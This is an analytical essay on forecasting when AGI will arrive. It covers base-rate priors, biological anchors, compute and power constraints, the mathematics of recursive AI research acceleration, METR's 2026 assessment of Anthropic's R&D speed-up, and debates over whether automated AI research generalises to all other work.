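Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may require much more new skill than going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks, or much less. The straight line on METR's chart tracks task length, and no known law makes each doubling as hard as the last. The best reason to extend the line is that it has held so far, through several changes in how companies train their models. That is a decent reason to extend it a year or two, but a weaker one to extend it ten.

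### Seventy years without success

The other approach ignores the trend and starts from the fact that nobody has built AGI. The simplest version is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. It assumes that each year has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first attempt every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible.

For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1 / (n + 1). The probability of n + m failures is likewise 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that n years of failure will continue for m more:

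P(no success in m more years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

AI became its own field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n = 70. The chance of success next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%, and the chance within ten years is 12%. The chance of no success within m years is 71 / (71 + m). It falls to one half at 71 years, which is the median wait, and to one tenth at 639 years, which is the 90th percentile.

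The length of the tail comes from not knowing p. This can be seen by comparing the rule with a forecaster who is certain that the chance is 1.4% every year:

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Years from now, rule of succession | Years from now, fixed 1.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 50 |
| 75% | 213 | 99 |
| 90% | 639 | 165 |
| 99% | 7,029 | 329 |

Under the rule, each further year of failure is evidence that p is small. If AGI still hasn't arrived 71 years from now, the median wait from then on will be 142 years. The forecaster with the fixed chance would still expect the same wait as before.

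The rule has three weaknesses. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. It also depends on when one starts counting. Someone who counts only the 14 years since neural networks became the leading approach to AI, in about 2012, gets a median wait of 15 years and a 90th percentile of 135. The most serious weakness is that the rule counts every year without AGI as the same kind of failure, so 2026, when AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, counts the same as 1974. As a result, its median date moved from 2091 to 2097 over the last three years, despite rapid progress.

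### Davidson's priors and Hanson's survey

Tom Davidson tried to repair the rule in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A prior is the probability assigned before looking at detailed evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use some general facts about research and technology but leave out how impressive current AI is and how much further it seems to have to go.

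His main change was to the chance of success in the first year, which Laplace's rule sets at one half. Davidson looked at how often people achieve comparable things, such as the central goal of an ambitious scientific field or a technology that transforms society, and preferred a figure of around 1 in 300. Writing f for this first-year chance, the formula becomes:

P(no success in m more years) = (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1)

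Setting f = 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting f = 1/300, with n = 70, lowers the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 12% to under 3% and raises the median wait to 369 years. This more sensible starting assumption makes AGI look much further off, if years are the right unit to count.

Davidson doubted that every year should count equally, because a year in which thousands of researchers use huge computers contains more attempts at AGI than a year in the 1960s did. He therefore also measured attempts by the growth of research effort and computing power, which raised the estimated chance of AGI in the near future. His central estimates, which combine these methods, were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

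Recent progress doesn't refute these figures, because Davidson meant them as a starting point to be updated with evidence he left out. Suppose that the AI progress since 2021 is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds of 8 to 92 become 80 to 92, and the chance rises from 8% to about 47%. With a factor of three, it rises to 21%. These factors are hypothetical, but they show that the forecast depends on how strongly recent progress favors AGI by 2036. Someone who stays near 8% today has to hold that this progress was almost as likely if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

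The economist Robin Hanson reached later dates by asking about a dozen experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human ability (*AI Progress Estimate*, 2012). They typically answered 5–10% and had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

This method is attractive because researchers know their own past better than they know the future. But it depends on a dozen informal answers, and Lewis's objection applies to it, because nobody has a unit for "distance to human ability". Its estimates are also very sensitive to recent progress. Much the same question in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave 19 years, down from centuries 11 years earlier. Anyone who cites Hanson's survey for a late date has to explain why the older answers are better.

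### Biological anchors

For several years the most influential forecast combined a trend with a separate estimate of the level that trend had to reach. Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), also for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

Cotra based the first answer on several comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems during evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between. The second answer came from trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the size of budgets. Together, the two answers gave a median of about 2050.

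The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. The computing power used to train the leading models has been growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have roughly tripled what each unit can achieve every year. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows about twelvefold a year and would cover all 17 orders of magnitude in 16 years. As long as growth stays this fast, even enormous uncertainty about how much compute is needed makes the date only modestly uncertain.

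Cotra's revised 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, according to a review by the research group Convergence Analysis. The lowest anchor was too low, because GPT-4 took more than ten times that much computation and did not transform the economy. The high anchors remain untested. Cotra now pays more attention to direct evidence on the speed of research, and Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of this evidence implies superintelligence within a year.

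### Why the chance may be highest in the next few years

The computing power used in the largest training runs can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. The performance of the best chips improves by about 35% a year, so most of the growth has come from buying more of them, and the cost of the largest run nearly triples each year. At that rate, a $10 billion run would be followed four years later by one costing about $770 billion, and a year after that by one costing $2.3 trillion, which is nearly 8% of the roughly $30 trillion the United States produces in a year.

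Revenue has helped pay for this growth, but the same arithmetic applies to it. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue was still growing tenfold each year and had reached the $10 billion range. Three more years at that rate would bring it to $10 trillion, a third the size of the American economy. A company could earn that much only if its AI were already transformative.

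Power and chips also limit growth. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity to be the tightest constraints. The largest single site they thought likely by then would draw about five gigawatts. If training compute grew fourfold a year for four more years, and the power needed for each operation fell as fast as its price, that site would need nearly 400 gigawatts, most of the average electricity use of the United States. Their estimate therefore supports fast growth until about 2030, but it is very hard to see how that growth could last to 2035.

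If progress depends on compute, the chance of AGI in any one year should be high while compute grows quickly and lower once that growth slows. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a 10% chance of AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year until the end of 2030 and by 60% a year after that.

| By the end of | Chance if fast growth continues | Chance if growth slows after 2030 |
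|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37% | 37% |
| 2040 | 80% | 49% |
| 2060 | 98% | 66% |
| 2100 | Over 99% | 85% |

In the right-hand column, the yearly chance of AGI is 11% until 2030 and 2% after that. The most likely time for AGI is then the next four years, the median is 2042, and there is a 15% chance that it arrives after 2100. One forecaster can consistently hold all three views. The 10% is invented, and a forecaster who thought AGI depends more on a new idea than on compute would choose a lower figure and get a flatter curve.

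The median is sensitive to when the slowdown begins. If fast growth lasts until 2035, the median moves from 2042 to 2033, because each additional tenfold increase takes one year instead of five. Effective compute could also keep growing as fast despite slower growth in spending, if AI takes over enough of the research that algorithms improve much faster than they have with human researchers.

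## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up progress

Most past progress in AI came from human researchers working with a growing supply of chips. AI now does part of that research. If it does enough, algorithms could improve faster and faster even while spending on chips slows, and forecasts that extend past trends will be too late. But if something else holds research back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, the extra labor will barely change when transformative AI arrives.

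### The loop, step by step

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design one better still.

In a present-day AI company, the loop starts with AI systems suggesting ideas, writing code and monitoring training runs. This labor goes into experiments, which test ideas by training models, most of them small, on the company's chips. Some experiments produce better algorithms, which get more capability from the same amount of computing. The company uses these algorithms to train its next model. That model is better at research, and if it also needs less computing to run, the company can run more copies on the same chips.

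The last step takes time because a better algorithm doesn't help until a company has trained a model with it. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered its estimated probability of very fast acceleration.

Such a loop can also fade. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence comes from putting intelligence to work on improving itself. A standard equation from the economics of research turns this into a precise condition:

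Growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, R is the amount of research per year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number produces less than twice the results. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If R grows at a steady rate, A eventually doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r.

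With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

Growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement brings the next one sooner. Growth is steady if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

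Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so the eleventh takes six weeks. With β = 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so the eleventh takes two years. AI does all of the research in both cases, so full automation isn't enough on its own to produce an intelligence explosion.

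### How much a shortage of chips would matter

That calculation treats research as pure labor. Experiments also need computing power, and economists often describe a pair of inputs like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is research output per year, L is research labor from people and AI, and K is computing power for experiments, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The share a is the weight of labor, and the elasticity σ measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labor, a company that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of labor to compute by about σ percent.

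With equal shares and σ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/K). If compute stays at today's level (K = 1), ten times the labor gives 2 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 1.8 times the output. As labor grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and Y approaches 2, so a company with unlimited researchers would do research only twice as fast as it does now.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. This table gives research output with equal shares and fixed compute:

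| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | No limit |

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labor. Most saw the time experiments take as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already queuing for chips. They guessed that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

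With equal shares, those guesses correspond to elasticities of 0.5 and about 0.93, which put the ceiling at 2 and over 10,000, respectively. The conversion is rough because the interviewees assumed that compute would keep growing, but the wide range shows how little anyone knew.

Whenever the elasticity is below 1, a loop on a fixed stock of chips must eventually slow down, because output approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but the condition for acceleration is stricter. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a formula with an elasticity of 1, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Only the labor part grows with A, so the loop accelerates only if 0.55 × r is above 1, which means r must be above about 1.8. Under this formula, the loop with r = 1.5 would fade.

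However, better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, twice as many if a test model needs half as much computing. Both inputs then grow with A, and r again only has to exceed 1. But this works only if small experiments are informative, and one of Forethought's interviewees warned that some techniques fail in small models and succeed in large ones. If companies must test ideas at close to the size of their biggest models, and those models keep growing, more efficient training may not let them run more useful experiments.

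Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute conflict. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they counted total research compute, they got an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make labor an excellent substitute for chips. The estimate fell to roughly zero when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models that compute could run. At that value, extra labor would be useless without extra chips. Total compute per researcher had risen sharply as chips became cheaper, but the leading models had grown so fast that a near-full-size experiment had not become cheaper. Four companies over a decade provide too little data to settle which measure is right.

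### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest were in other companies and nonprofits.

Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with code, then handles parts of projects and finally runs whole research cycles. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers raised compute as a possible limit, and five raised data.

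Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to try, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. If this is right, a company could automate all its coding and still be held back by a lack of good ideas.

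Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the difference to having watched progress from inside. Sceptics pointed out that companies have reasons to exaggerate to please investors. The sample can't show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team recruited ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations.

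### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published direct evidence on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

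The public part of METR's case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's progress since October 2025, a period of about a year, would have taken roughly two years at the earlier pace.

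Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

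The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic's models alone is the better guide.

Including unreleased models makes a large difference to whether AI progress appears to have sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the model Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

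Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

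The AI share is the weakest of these numbers. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

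There is some reason to trust it. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though this too rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) rejected an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, and in November METR challenged this as too cautious. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the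 company's early warning threshold.

METR was describing people who work faster with AI's help. It judged that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

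Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, so Google's statements don't fully agree.

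OpenAI's figures on code and experiments measure the inputs to research, while Anthropic's and Google's indices measure its output. Both indices rose, but only Anthropic's accelerated, which could mean that Anthropic is further along or that its index exaggerates the change. Acceleration at one company is weak evidence that progress is accelerating across the field.

### How 1.7-fold became 2027

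The AI Futures Project's forecast changed more in response to METR's report than any other published forecast. The project's model simulates the feedback loop by estimating how AI's coding ability and "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, improve as effective compute grows, and how much each then speeds up further progress.

The August version also came with a much simpler calculation of when a company would have an automated coder, an AI that it would rather keep than its human software engineers. The calculation assumes that the gain from AI grows exponentially, where the gain is u − 1 and u is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 in August, that the gain doubles every five months, and that a company would have an automated coder when u reached 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the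 calculation gives a date of May 2028.

The project's overall forecasts for this milestone were more spread out. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure, 1.72. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. In August, the same group had estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. By its November estimate, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

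To speed up progress 1.7-fold, researchers would have to work more than 1.7 times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute on its usual trend, labor must rise 2.6-fold to raise research output 1.7-fold, because 2.6^0.55 is about 1.7.

The project then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
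| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each benchmark gain speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now consider 2027 likely, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

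The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them draw on data from Anthropic and several start from METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, the results that start from it are too high as well. The February date is also doubtful because the model behind it gave the outcome only a 4% chance, so the model is probably wrong somewhere, and the simulated histories that match the outcome are among its fastest. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. However, the methods that only extend a trend could be too slow, because they leave out any further acceleration from automation.

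### Whether AI deserves the credit

Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings in an explainer, but later changed position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold, with no help from AI.

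Tadepalli also considers such an increase very likely. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company gives them more chips to test them on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates from the exponents in Greenblatt's formula that if labor and compute both grow by the same factor, 55% of the gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. Taking 55% of METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI.

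One reply is that the extra chips might not have been worth buying without AI, so AI is still the ultimate cause. That is a fair account of the past but less helpful for a forecast, because a company can't keep increasing its research compute faster and faster for long. Another reply is that Anthropic may have been unable to get the extra chips, since compute is expensive and chips used for experiments can't serve customers. The strength of this second reply depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew, which isn't public.

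The choice of benchmark data and the division of credit together determine how surprising METR's report is. This table gives the speed-up due to AI under each combination:

| | AI responsible for 80% | AI responsible for 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only (1.9 times as fast) | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| All developers' models (1.4 times as fast) | 1.32 | 1.18 |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The lowest figure fits that forecast and the next is barely above it, whereas the top left figure led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast to 2027. Public evidence doesn't rule out any of the four figures.

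Tadepalli's other main objection is to employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but some explainers used them to show that AI alone could account for the acceleration. Tadepalli himself had done so, with a more cautious figure of 7.

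In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold increase in labor raises output 2.9-fold, and cutting compute by 91% would cancel this gain. So a researcher who really is seven times as fast with AI should prefer to lose 91% of the company's experimental compute rather than lose AI. By a similar calculation, Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers to keep AI. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

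OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast with the newer model, enough to speed up overall progress by 10–12%. This probably understates AI's total help because the researchers compared the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. The survey also covered only OpenAI, and Anthropic's tools may be better. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is slightly larger than 10–12%.

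Past evidence gives reason to doubt self-reported speedups. METR (2025) found that developers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed AI had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's best guess for the gain in spring 2026 was about 1.55x, while an Anthropic survey had averaged 4x. Lifland and colleagues argue that consistent exaggeration would affect the trend less than the level, since the reported gain still doubled several times in under a year. Their argument fails if people exaggerate more as excitement about AI grows.

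Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks. If better internal models were already the key to faster progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models, so this is only moderate evidence.

### Whether the loop is strong enough to run away

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that keeping up the current pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that ideas get harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down.

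This last point corresponds to a high β in the growth equation. It also means that Google's index could stay steady even if AI greatly raised research productivity, because the growing difficulty of research could offset the gains. Steady progress of this kind gives little reason to expect an explosion.

A simple multiplier converts Naam's estimate into a speed-up. Suppose each unit of progress from other sources improves AI enough to add another s units, which add s² more, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − s). At s = 1 the sum has no limit and the loop sustains itself. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, which raises progress by only 11–25%. A 1.7-fold speed-up would need s = 0.41.

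If METR's guess is right, the loop was already much stronger in October than Naam estimated, but still had less than half the strength it needs to run away. The comparison is rough because the multiplier describes a loop that has had time to settle, while Anthropic's had been speeding up for only a year. People who expect an explosion would say that s rises as AI takes over more of the research, but a single measurement isn't enough to determine how fast.

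Naam also argued in the essay that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, at least weakens that claim. In November, Naam responded that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and called this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Naam had said from the start that the essay could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

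The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cautions against reading too much into Anthropic's chart of automated research tasks, the same kind of data that the AI Futures Project extended to late 2027. The highest level of automation on the chart was still at 0%. He argues that delegating tasks doesn't guarantee automating a whole process, which in turn doesn't guarantee faster progress. For example, many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and can't be specified well enough to delegate, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every specified task.

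This is a good argument against turning a chart of tasks directly into a date. It is weaker against METR's main finding, because METR measured how fast models improved, not how much work people delegated. But the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

### What the loop does to the date

Views about the loop can matter more than views about how far there is to go. Suppose one forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher needs 10 more years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and another thinks it needs 40. This table gives the wait under four assumptions:

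| Pace of progress from now on | 10 years of progress needed | 40 years of progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace at once | 10 years | 40 years |
| Starts at 1.9 times the old pace, and the extra speed fades over a few years | 9 years | 39 years |
| Stays at 1.9 times the old pace | 5 years | 21 years |
| Starts at 1.9 times the old pace and doubles every year | 2.2 years | 4 years |

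In the last row, a 30-year disagreement shrinks to less than two years, so a forecaster who expects a runaway loop can be very unsure how hard the problem is and still be confident of an early date. But the yearly doubling is an assumption. METR measured one increase in pace, which fits every row except the first, so a forecaster has to choose among the other three mostly by weighing arguments about chips, ideas and returns to research.

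A lasting 1.9-fold speed-up only brings the 40-year forecaster's date forward to 2047, and it would take a runaway feedback loop to bring it close to 2030. All these dates are for AI that excels at AI research. Tadepalli notes that METR's report offers no evidence on whether such an AI would soon master other kinds of work.

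## From automated AI research to all other work

The AI Futures Project expects AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to arrive soon after a superhuman AI researcher, with a fair chance of both in 2027. Tadepalli objects that the project's model treats getting from the superhuman researcher to the broader AI as simply more AI research, so any sign of faster AI research also counts as a sign of superintelligence. Many people who forecast late dates reject that assumption because they expect AI to stall outside AI research, where data are hard to collect. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't tried to settle the question.

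Getting from automated AI research to AI that can do all other work takes four claims:

- Automated researchers find much better ways of training AI.
- Those methods also work on tasks where success is hard to check.
- The data needed to learn other jobs exist, or AI companies can make them.
- Physical work follows soon afterwards.

Suppose two forecasters both expect automated AI research in 2028. One allows a year for better methods, no extra time for data and two years for physical work, and arrives at 2031. The other allows 5, 10 and 15 years, and arrives at 2058. They agree completely about AI research and still differ by 27 years. (Some of this work could happen at the same time, which would bring the later date forward.)

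### Patel's case for a short step

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, used to think superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. AI would then be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

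The argument starts from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability.

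Patel thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so inventing group theory is worth more than settling a thousand small conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can find out by trying it. A persistent system that combines ideas from many fields could therefore make a lot of progress. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its main ingredient, attention, before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

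The comparison with mathematics is good, but checking an idea takes far more resources in AI research. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct, whereas a training experiment takes chips and time and gives a noisy result.

### Whether better methods carry over

Cindy Wu, a reader of the essay, objected that someone has to define a measure of progress before AI can improve on it. She thinks that turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat is most of the work of making AGI.

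Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and whether a model that has only seen text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These measures don't test performance in a particular job, but Patel argues that learning methods are general, so a method that does well on them should help elsewhere too. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and making images. Companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the models then became useful in many other fields.

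This is decent evidence that better methods improve nearly everything, but weaker evidence that they bring everything up to human level. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. He predicts that automated research will produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, after which AI will be general in the way people are. But the earlier progress produced a model that solves famous mathematics problems and can't edit his videos. The same amount of progress again could improve both abilities and still leave a similar gap between them. The earlier progress also relied on several years of growth in computing power and feedback from users, which a year of automated research would not supply.

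Some people who are optimistic about AI expect such a gap. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a period of several years, around 2030, in which AI is vastly better than people at formal subjects but worse at most white-collar jobs. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips. This would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature. On that view, good ideas become the bottleneck, and the loop mostly produces better versions of what already exists.

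### Where the data would come from

Wu's objection also concerned data, and Patel has new evidence on this. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which had contributed more to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Data had contributed more, and it had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers did that work without being experts in anything else, so Patel expects automated researchers to be able to do it too.

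The study covers public collections of text, which limits how widely its result applies. A better filter can find the best descriptions of a job among billions of pages, but it can't recover what nobody wrote down. Very few transcripts of psychotherapy or business negotiations are available because the conversations are private, and there may be no video of someone operating an unusual factory machine. Records also show only what happened, so a company's files show whom it hired but not how the rejected candidates would have done.

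The remaining option is to learn on the job, which takes time if results come slowly. If it takes a year to find out whether a management decision was good, an AI that needs ten rounds of trial and error needs ten years, however fast it thinks. Running 10,000 copies in 10,000 companies gives it 10,000 results after the first year, which may be enough if the lessons are the same everywhere. Extra copies don't help if each lesson depends on having applied the one before. This approach also requires companies to employ the AI managers while they are still mediocre.

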